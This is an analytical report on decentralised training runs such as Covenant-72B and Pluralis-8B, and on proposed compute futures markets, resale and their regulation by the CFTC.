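| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Calculating 82% of the time |
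| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 sites on average, with at least 8 B200s each | Calculating 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis's own | 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster |

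The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers lent by companies and individuals around the world, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar et al., 2024). The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7%. Epoch AI finds INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used similar compute, so the small amount of compute used to train it may explain much of the gap.

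Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues measured the model's MMLU score at 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. Consilience had seen more text per parameter than Covenant-72B, so too little training text alone doesn't explain the score. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the run proved that the network could train a large model, and announces a move to smaller experiments. PsycheFoundation's model page lists a series of 4-billion-parameter models from the new phase. Nous also planned to adapt a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance had already trained.

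Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these runs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system paid participants for useful work. To catch cheats, a validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and the system used 17 of those updates.

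The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6%, and used a little over half the training compute. It did worse on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning, where it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so Covenant also benefited from better public training data. A final training stage on selected data, including worked instructions, probably helped too, because *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives an MMLU score of only 61.1% for the model at about 1 trillion tokens. The comparison shows that a scattered network can train a decent model of this size, but not how much training over the network reduced the model's quality.

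Covenant's 94.5% efficiency is the share of time that sites spent calculating. They calculated for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. The figure doesn't measure how much of the chips' speed they used. The batch sizes imply that each B200 performed about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second while calculating, or 24% of its 16-bit peak. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) puts the equivalent figure for Llama 3.1 405B at 38–43%.

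The reported connection speeds also seem too low. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second. The whole exchange took 70 seconds, so the sites probably had faster connections.

Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular idea of training on home computers. Most contributors used consumer GPUs, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The model learned almost as well as a centrally trained reference model. But Pluralis kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. Its approach is also meant to keep any participant from getting the complete model, so someone who contributes a GPU may not get a copy to run.

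These runs are small by rental standards, and a renter who can find a large enough cluster doesn't need a scattered network. In 40 days, 22 rented H100s running at 40% of peak could have done as much calculation as Pluralis-8B's entire network, for about $50,000. About 150 could have matched Covenant-72B's total in 90 days.

0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model, larger than any in the table, over ordinary 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. The release doesn't establish how much text the company trained the model on, and the company promised to publish the parameters only after retraining the model. The claim is weak evidence until outsiders can test it.

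These groups trained some of their later models on a single cluster. Prime Intellect, for example, trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on 512 H200s, starting from an existing open-weight model. The company had good reasons to demonstrate its decentralised methods, so its choice suggests that a single cluster was still more practical for a serious model.

### A thousandfold gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. But scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued:

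Years to close the gap = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, and it doubts that scattered networks can gather enough hardware to keep up that pace. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. That speed would support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network is a more hopeful comparison because its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin miners earn money for their work, though, and an AI network would need revenue to pay its participants similarly.

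The runs since then have fallen behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated that the largest existing runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B finished within that range. If the trend had continued, the record would have passed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2026.

The gap in speed may also be wider than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network performed 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 4,000 times less than the data centre.

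Large clusters also have communication problems. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly less than the 2028 run imagined earlier. This could slow the developers with the largest clusters, but scattered networks would still be far behind them for several years.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

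Reinforcement learning is easier to split across separate machines than pre-training because much of the work is generating attempts. A machine can generate an answer to a mathematics problem without exchanging data with the others until it finishes. The scored attempts then go to a smaller group of closely linked GPUs, which updates the model.

A 10,000-token attempt takes up well under a megabyte, so even a slow connection can send it quickly. The updated parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each and need more than eight minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second, but machines can keep working with an old version of the model during the download. In practice, the attempts often come from a version two to five updates behind the current one.

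Generating attempts, unlike updating the model, can run anywhere. It also takes more GPU-hours than updating does, because it uses the chips less efficiently.

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter model over a network anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating the model's attempts used four times as much compute as training on them. The system discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score, because the model couldn't learn from them which approach was better. This increased the share of work that scattered machines could do.

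INTELLECT-2's developers reported small improvements over its starting model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, on mathematics and programming tests. QwQ-32B could already reason well, so INTELLECT-2 shows that scattered machines can refine a strong model but doesn't show whether they can create one.

### The blocks a renter can reserve

Renters can often get clusters sized between a single GPU and a whole data centre. Under AWS's published terms in 2025, customers could reserve a Capacity Block of up to 64 eight-GPU servers, or 512 GPUs, on a fast network. Reservations lasted from one day to about six months and could be made up to eight weeks in advance. Google Cloud offered reservations of up to 90 days, and Lambda sold clusters of 16 to 512 GPUs for a few weeks at a time. A customer who wants thousands of linked GPUs usually has to negotiate a contract for a year or more.

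A block of 512 H100s running at 40% of peak would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3's training run and nearly seven times as much as Covenant-72B's. The main drawback is that it would take much longer than DeepSeek did with a cluster four times as large.

A GPT-4-sized run in 90 days needs about 6,400 H100s in one cluster, or 12.5 of these blocks. Someone who couldn't rent such a cluster might join separate blocks with DiLoCo, but would need extra compute to make up for the loss in quality. As an illustration, assume the loss that Epoch AI calculated for eight sites keeps growing at the same rate:

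Extra compute factor for 23 blocks: 1.5^(ln 23 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 1.84

GPUs needed: 6,400 × 1.84 ≈ 11,800, or 23 blocks of 512

The renter would pay 84% more than for a single cluster and have to find 23 blocks at roughly the same time, which would be very hard in a shortage like the one in early 2026. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a run of this size on separately rented blocks, so the quality loss could be larger than estimated.

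However, the blocks might not all have to start on the same day. Google researchers used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips, adding up to 12 more groups for part of the run. With the most extra capacity, training took 62% of the original time, compared with 80% when they added the same capacity to ordinary training. Test scores stayed about the same. If the method also works between competing clouds, a renter could use it to add blocks as they become available and drop them when their contracts end.

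## Whether exchanges and futures for compute would widen access

A renter who wants to combine blocks of GPUs from several clouds has to find the blocks, agree a price with each seller and hope they are all available at the same time. An organised market could make this easier. The White House argued in its AI Action Plan that companies often have to sign long contracts with hyperscalers to get large-scale compute, which puts it out of reach for most academics and many start-ups. It thought financial markets could help, as they had with other goods. These include spot markets, where people buy something for immediate delivery, and forward markets, where they agree today on a price for later delivery.

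"Compute market" can mean a place to buy time on GPUs, possibly from another customer who no longer needs it. It can also mean a market in futures, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of renting GPUs in a later month. The futures that US exchanges have proposed pay out only in money, so a start-up could profit from them and still lack the GPUs to train its model.

### The supporters' case

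OneChronos, which runs auctions for financial trading, wants to auction compute too. Its partner, Auctionomics, was co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel Prize for work on auctions and helped design the US government's sales of radio spectrum. In Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), OneChronos's chief executive, Kelly Littlepage, says that being unable to resell an asset can greatly reduce its value. With a spot market, every buyer of compute could also sell it, and newcomers would have far more places to buy from. Milgrom's co-founder, Silvia Console Battilana, expects that futures would increase investment and competition.

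In a May announcement by CME Group (2026), which runs some of the largest US futures exchanges, Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, said that the lack of any way to hedge had held back spending on data centres. To hedge is to take a position that pays off when prices move against you. According to *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* (Kutler, 2026), Wilson also thinks compute futures would make capital cheaper. He has a financial interest in the plan, because DRW backs Silicon Data, which compiles CME's price indices.

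Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An exchange publishes prices for future months, so a newcomer can tell whether an offer is fair.
2. Users buy futures to fix their costs, and owners of GPUs sell them to fix their income.
3. Lenders see that the owners' income is steadier and charge them less interest.
4. Owners build more data centres, and rents fall.
5. Owners no longer need one customer for five years, so they offer shorter contracts to smaller customers.

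Public prices are the most plausible benefit of compute markets. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in an August announcement from CME Group (2026) that two companies could pay wildly different prices for the same capacity without knowing who got the better deal. Small buyers probably have the most to gain from a benchmark, since large ones already see many offers. But they don't need futures to get one, because several companies already publish GPU rental prices. Futures would add a price for next year or the year after, which would help a laboratory decide whether to start a project now or wait.

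### The planned contracts

CME Group's *Compute Futures* describes two futures contracts, one based on Silicon Data's index of H100 rental prices and the other on its B200 index. Both indices measure on-demand prices at neoclouds and exclude hyperscalers. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for an average month, so it gains $7.30 if the index rises by one cent an hour. Customers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months, and CME would settle them in cash.

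At $2.60 an hour, one contract covers $1,898 of rent, so even a university group with a single GPU could use one. A GPT-4-sized training run would need about 19,000 contracts.

Several competitors have similar plans. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, intends to use an index from Ornn. Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age* (2026) describes that index as tracking spot prices from live trades. Nodal Exchange, best known for electricity futures, announced a contract in September with the start-up Compute Desk, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). A fourth company, Architect, said in May that it would open a compute exchange, as Willkie's *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026) notes.

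| Exchange | Index provider | What the index covers |
|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | On-demand neocloud rents for the H100 and B200 |
| ICE | Ornn | Spot prices from live trades |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | Rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and Blackwell chips |

Compute has no agreed basic unit yet. The Chinese company DataCanvas charges customers by the "degree of compute", which is 312 trillion FLOP per second for one hour, or about a third of what an H100 could do at its peak. This unit makes different chips easy to compare, but it ignores memory and the links between chips.

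A futures contract could also cover tokens, the subject of *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). A token contract would suit a company that pays to use somebody else's model better than it would suit a company that rents GPUs. GPU rental prices rose in 2026 while token prices fell, so a contract on one would have been a poor hedge for the other.

### Hedging 1,000 GPUs

As an illustration, suppose a start-up will need 1,000 H100s for three months next year. Futures for those months trade at $2.60 per GPU-hour, and the start-up buys enough to cover all its rent:

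GPU-hours: 1,000 × 730 × 3 = 2.19 million

Contracts: 2.19 million ÷ 730 = 3,000, or 1,000 for each month

Rent at the fixed price: 2.19 million × $2.60 = $5.69 million

Gain if the index rises to $3.50: 2.19 million × ($3.50 − $2.60) = $1.97 million

If the supplier also charges $3.50, the rent comes to $7.67 million. The gain on the futures brings the cost back down to $5.69 million, exactly what the start-up planned to spend. More generally, ignoring trading fees:

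Net cost per GPU-hour = futures price + (rent paid − index)

The part in brackets is called the basis. If it stays the same, the start-up can budget for it. The risk that it changes is called basis risk.

| What happens | Rent | Gain or loss on futures | Net cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and supplier's price both rise to $3.50 | $7.67 million | +$1.97 million | $2.60 |
| Index rises to $3.50, supplier charges $4.20 | $9.20 million | +$1.97 million | $3.30 |
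| Index and supplier's price both fall to $1.80 | $3.94 million | −$1.75 million | $2.60 |
| Index falls to $1.87, supplier charges $3.59 | $7.86 million | −$1.60 million | $4.32 |

In the last case, the start-up would have been better off without the hedge. That case is plausible. Augment's *Kalshi Priced Compute. OpenAI's Exposure May Be Different* reports that over six months, prices for one-year reserved contracts rose about 38% while listed spot prices fell about 28%. The table applies both changes to a starting price of $2.60. Augment is a commercial site and its figures are hard to check, although the 38% matches SemiAnalysis's figure for one-year contracts.

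Augment also puts the price of reserved H100s at hyperscalers at around $7.50 an hour, compared with a little over $2 for spot rental at neoclouds. CME's contract would give little protection to a customer paying the hyperscaler price. It best suits someone who rents H100s on demand from a neocloud, as many small users do. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* gives the harder example of a company that rents H200s in one region and has to hedge with an H100 or B200 index compiled from many places.

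Small firms may also struggle to find the cash to hedge. Futures exchanges require a deposit and collect losses as they occur, usually daily. If the deposit were 20% of the contracts' value, the start-up would have to put up $1.14 million. If the index then fell to $1.80 before the rental began, it would owe another $1.75 million before it had saved anything on rent. A large company could borrow the money, but a start-up might have to abandon the hedge at a loss.

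A small customer might do better to ask its cloud provider for a fixed price and let the provider trade the futures. Households get fixed electricity tariffs in much the same way, usually without buying futures themselves. This is probably the most realistic way for futures to help a small customer, if cloud companies have to compete for its business.

The start-up still has no GPUs because, as Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* points out, no chips change hands in this kind of trade. In a shortage like the one in early 2026, a hedge would have given the start-up more money to bid with. But if everyone looking for GPUs had hedged, they would all have had more money to bid for the same chips.

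### A good that nobody can store

For goods that can be stored, storage ties the futures price to today's price. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel and storing it for three months costs $2, including interest. If a three-month future sold for $85, a trader could buy oil, store it, sell the future and make a safe $3 a barrel. Enough traders would do this to pull the futures price back towards $82.

This trade, called cash-and-carry, is impossible with compute, because an unused GPU-hour in March can't be delivered in June. Finance Magnates describes a working paper, based on data from Silicon Data and Ornn, that concludes:

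Futures price = expected rent + risk premium

Longer rental contracts may set only an upper limit on futures prices. If futures became very expensive, a trader could lease GPUs for a year, rent them out month by month and sell futures against the income. Traders have no equally simple trade when futures are too cheap, because GPU time can't be stored, so they can't sell time they don't have and buy it back later.

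Electricity has the same problem, and economists have studied it for longer. Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026) cites a well-known model by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon from 2002. In their model, power producers sell to retailers, who in turn supply customers at a fixed price. The gap between the futures price and the expected spot price depends on two features of the spot price:

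Risk premium = a × variance + b × skewness, where a is negative and b is positive

Variance measures how much the price fluctuates, and positive skewness means that it occasionally jumps very high. When prices vary only moderately, both power producers and retailers tend to earn more when demand is high. Both can reduce their risk by selling futures, which pushes the futures price below the expected spot price. But a price spike causes retailers heavy losses, because they have to buy expensive power and can't charge their customers more, so they will pay extra for futures if they fear spikes.

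An AI start-up that charges a fixed monthly subscription is in a similar position to the retailers. After the rises of 2026, buyers like this may be worried enough to pay more than the expected rent, which would make hedging expensive when they want it most. But many neoclouds have large debts and would want to fix their income, so they might sell futures cheaply. Until trading starts, it's hard to guess which group would have more influence on prices.

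Compute prices may jump less than electricity prices, because a training run can often wait a week for a cheaper machine, while most people won't wait that long for electricity. Unlike electricity, GPUs also become outdated, so a three-year H100 future is partly a bet on how good Nvidia's next chips will be.

A commodity that can't be stored can still have a futures market. The CFTC mentions electricity as a precedent, and power companies have hedged with futures for decades.

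*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint, considers another risk for buyers of actual capacity, which is that the seller fails before it delivers. With a future, the exchange's clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the payment, but it doesn't find replacement GPUs for a customer whose neocloud has gone bankrupt.

### Cheaper loans and shorter contracts

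Wilson's argument depends on how much a neocloud would save and how much of the saving its customers would see. As an illustration, suppose a neocloud borrows $300 million to buy 10,000 H100s, rents them out 80% of the time and uses futures to get its interest rate cut by two percentage points:

GPU-hours rented in a year: 10,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 ≈ 70 million

Interest saved: $300 million × 0.02 = $6 million

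Saving per GPU-hour: $6 million ÷ 70 million ≈ 9 cents

Even if the neocloud passed on the whole saving, a rent of $2.60 would fall by only about 3%. For a GPT-4-sized run, that would cut about $1.2 million from a bill of more than $33 million. Cheaper loans would matter more if they let companies build data centres that no lender would otherwise finance.

Lenders often accept GPUs as security for loans, and futures prices would help them judge what the chips will be worth later, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). But CME's contracts extend only three years ahead, while neoclouds often rely on customer contracts of four or five years. If memory chips and electricity are also scarce, extra lending could partly just raise the prices data-centre builders pay for them.

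The idea that futures would lead to shorter contracts has a more serious weakness. A neocloud could rent to a series of small customers for three months each and use futures to protect itself against falling prices. But it would still worry about empty machines. Suppose the neocloud in the example rents out its GPUs only 60% of the time instead of 80%:

Lost income: 10,000 × 8,760 × 0.2 × $2.60 ≈ $46 million a year

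If the index stays at $2.60, the futures pay nothing towards this loss, which is more than seven times the interest saved. The index might well stay there for some time, because posted on-demand prices change slowly. A five-year customer protects the neocloud against both low prices and idle machines, so lenders will probably still prefer one.

Li accepts part of this criticism. She has said that futures can't fix weak demand or badly spent capital, but can help a company separate the risk of changing market prices from the risks of its own business.

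It is also uncertain whether futures would make sellers compete harder, as Console Battilana expects. In a standard economic model by Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila (1993), two producers with no forward market supply two-thirds as much as they would under full competition. When each can sell some output in advance, both try to win customers early, and supply rises to four-fifths, which would benefit renters. But Pär Holmberg and Bert Willems later showed that sellers who trade options as well as forward contracts can compete less and charge more. Both results come from simplified models, so they mainly show that the effect depends on which contracts the large cloud companies trade and how they trade them.

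### Auctions and resale

Markets for actual GPU time could do more for outsiders, because GPU time is what they lack. OneChronos is seeking approval for a marketplace that accounts for the differences between orders. Littlepage doesn't want to copy the oil market, and he told Axios that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity", according to Finance Magnates.

These differences matter most for training. A team that needs 600 linked GPUs has little use for 200 in one place and 400 in another. If it has to bid for the GPUs separately, it may win only some and pay for machines it can't use. Auction designers deal with this by allowing bids for a whole package, which the bidder either gets in full or not at all.

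Suppose a cloud company auctions a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. A large developer offers $2,000 an hour for all of them. One start-up offers $1,500 an hour for 600, and another offers $660 an hour for 300. A seller who prefers to deal with one customer would choose the large developer. An auction that compares combinations of bids would choose the start-ups, which together offer $2,160 an hour and leave 100 GPUs for other buyers.

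This removes the extra trouble of dealing with small customers, which now puts them at a disadvantage with neoclouds, but they still have less money. If the large developer raises its offer to $2,200, it gets the whole cluster.

Resale would help with long contracts. Take the developer who needs 90 days for a GPT-4-sized run but has to pay $132 million for a full year. If it could resell the last nine months at 70% of the price it paid, the cost would fall considerably:

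First three months: $33 million

Loss on the other nine: $99 million × 0.3 ≈ $30 million

Total: about $63 million

That is still almost twice what a 90-day contract at the same hourly price would cost, but it is less than half of $132 million. Resale could therefore save this developer about $69 million, compared with $1.2 million from the cheaper loans in the earlier example.

Some customers already resell compute. AWS has let customers sell unused reservations for ordinary servers since 2012. The San Francisco Compute Company's founders had to rent a cluster for much longer than they wanted, so they sublet the time they didn't need, then built a marketplace where others could do the same.

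A cloud company may not want its customers to resell capacity, though, because they would compete with it for new business. It also has to worry about security and who is using its machines. Easy resale would also make it less risky for customers to hold more capacity than they need. Some would buy extra to profit from a shortage, so resale could make GPUs harder to find at first, even as it brought idle ones into use.

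### Frankfurt's exchange and Amazon's auction

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, tried something similar. With the Berlin software company Zimory, it set up the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, where customers could buy processing, memory and storage from several providers in standard units on standard terms. The partners planned to open it in 2014, started full trading in 2015, and closed it in 2016 because it attracted too little business.

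One likely reason is that cloud customers usually wanted databases, support and software that worked with their existing systems as well as a machine, and those extras made it hard to switch providers. GPU rental is a better candidate in this respect, because an H100 is much the same everywhere and training teams often bring their own software. The Frankfurt exchange still shows that people who say they want cheaper, interchangeable compute may not buy it on an exchange. Deutsche Börse doesn't seem to have given up on the idea, since one of its subsidiaries owns Nodal.

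Amazon's experience is a warning that a seller can control what looks like a market price. From 2009, AWS let customers bid for spare machines and published a spot price that appeared to follow supply and demand. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues studied the price history in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013) and concluded that bids usually didn't determine the price. They thought it more likely that Amazon was setting a hidden minimum that moved at random within a narrow range. Amazon stopped using bids in 2017 and now changes spot prices gradually.

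Amazon still provided cheap machines to people with small budgets, which the Frankfurt exchange did not manage to do. Amazon sold them its spare capacity without an outside exchange. But a futures contract based on Amazon's early prices would have been a bet on a formula that Amazon controlled.

### The regulator's doubts

The CFTC has to consider the same danger, because an American exchange may list only futures that aren't easy to manipulate. In its August request for comment, the CFTC said compute might not yet be uniform, standardised or widely traded enough to support futures, and that dominant companies might be able to influence prices. It asked what would stop a cloud provider from shifting an index by changing its posted rates, moving capacity on or off a trading venue, or timing its deals.

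The following illustration shows why this could be tempting. A trader holds 10,000 contracts and tries to raise the index by overpaying for some GPUs:

Gain if the index rises by 10 cents: 10,000 × 730 × $0.10 = $730,000

Cost of paying $1 too much for 500 GPUs for a month: 500 × 730 × $1 = $365,000

The trader makes money if 500 overpriced rentals move the index by 10 cents. They might in a small market, but they wouldn't in one with tens of thousands of similar deals. Index providers can throw out suspicious prices, and exchanges can limit how many contracts one trader holds, but the CFTC would have to be confident that both could see enough of the market to do so.

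*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that more than 100 responses had arrived by late October. 金融界 describes two that disagree. In one, Andrawes Bahou, who runs Compute Desk, warned that somebody would very likely manipulate an index built on short-term rentals, because the samples are small and moving the price costs little. In the other, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without an American futures market, price-setting could move to scattered or offshore venues.

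Both have something to gain, since Compute Desk sells a competing index and Andreessen Horowitz supports the development of compute derivatives. But Bahou's argument doesn't depend on his motives, and Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has made a similar one. He thinks compute futures could be useful in principle but worries that related companies could trade with each other in a thin market to create an impression of demand.

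Andreessen Horowitz's point is also reasonable, but it supports having some American market soon rather than trusting any particular index. Attracting more traders is one way to make small trades matter less. Jump Trading plans to quote prices to buyers and sellers of CME's contracts, and DRW plans to trade them with three teams. This would make the futures easier to trade, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the rental market behind the index, where the problem is.

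The CFTC also asked whether futures would change how providers divide capacity among buyers. This is close to the White House's question about access, and for now the CFTC doesn't claim to know the answer.

### Still waiting in December 2026

CME hoped to start trading on 5 October. The CFTC normally has 45 days to review a new contract submitted for its approval and can take another 45 if the contract raises "novel or complex issues", as Argus Media explains in a report on a different CME product. On 21 September the CFTC told CME it was extending the review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026).

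The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission then asked for more time. CME agreed in a letter on 4 November to a further 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. According to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, the Financial Times reported that the delay would last at least 60 days and that trading would start in early 2027 at the earliest. Sixty days from 9 November is 8 January, so on this timetable the contracts were still under review in December 2026.

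The CFTC doesn't seem hostile to compute derivatives. Its chairman, Michael Selig, has said America can't win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for compute, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*. The Financial Times's source said the regulator wanted the market to work from the start and wouldn't let Wall Street rush it. The CFTC planned more meetings with the companies that compile the indices.

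Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. 聯合新聞網 reports only that Kalshi had announced plans for one, so the two reports may refer to different products.

### Customer checks and export controls

A market that makes compute easier to get could also help people whom governments want to keep from getting it. The CFTC calls compute geopolitically sensitive and asks whether trading it requires stricter customer checks than trading other commodities. For cash-settled futures, the main concern would be money laundering, since a company under export controls would receive only money. A venue that sells GPU time could give that company access to the compute itself.

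US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but as of 2025 they mostly didn't prevent a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on AWS servers with A100s and H100s. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to extend the controls to remote use, but it didn't become law before the session ended.

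Resale could make remote use harder to trace. A cloud company may check its own customer carefully but know nothing about the start-up that rents half the cluster from that customer, or about whoever uses the start-up's account. A large buyer could also rent many small blocks from different sellers and join them for one training run. If it did this with the 23 blocks of 512 GPUs imagined in the last section, each seller would see only an ordinary medium-sized customer.

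In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. Even with such a rule, each company would see only its own part of a run spread over several clouds.

A central marketplace could make this easier to police, because it would have a record of everything a customer bought through it and could bar the customer from reselling to strangers. But checks take time and money, and much of the cost is the same for large and small buyers. If checking a new customer cost $2,000, it would add little to the bill of a developer renting 6,400 GPUs, but it would more than double the bill of a student renting one H100 for a month.
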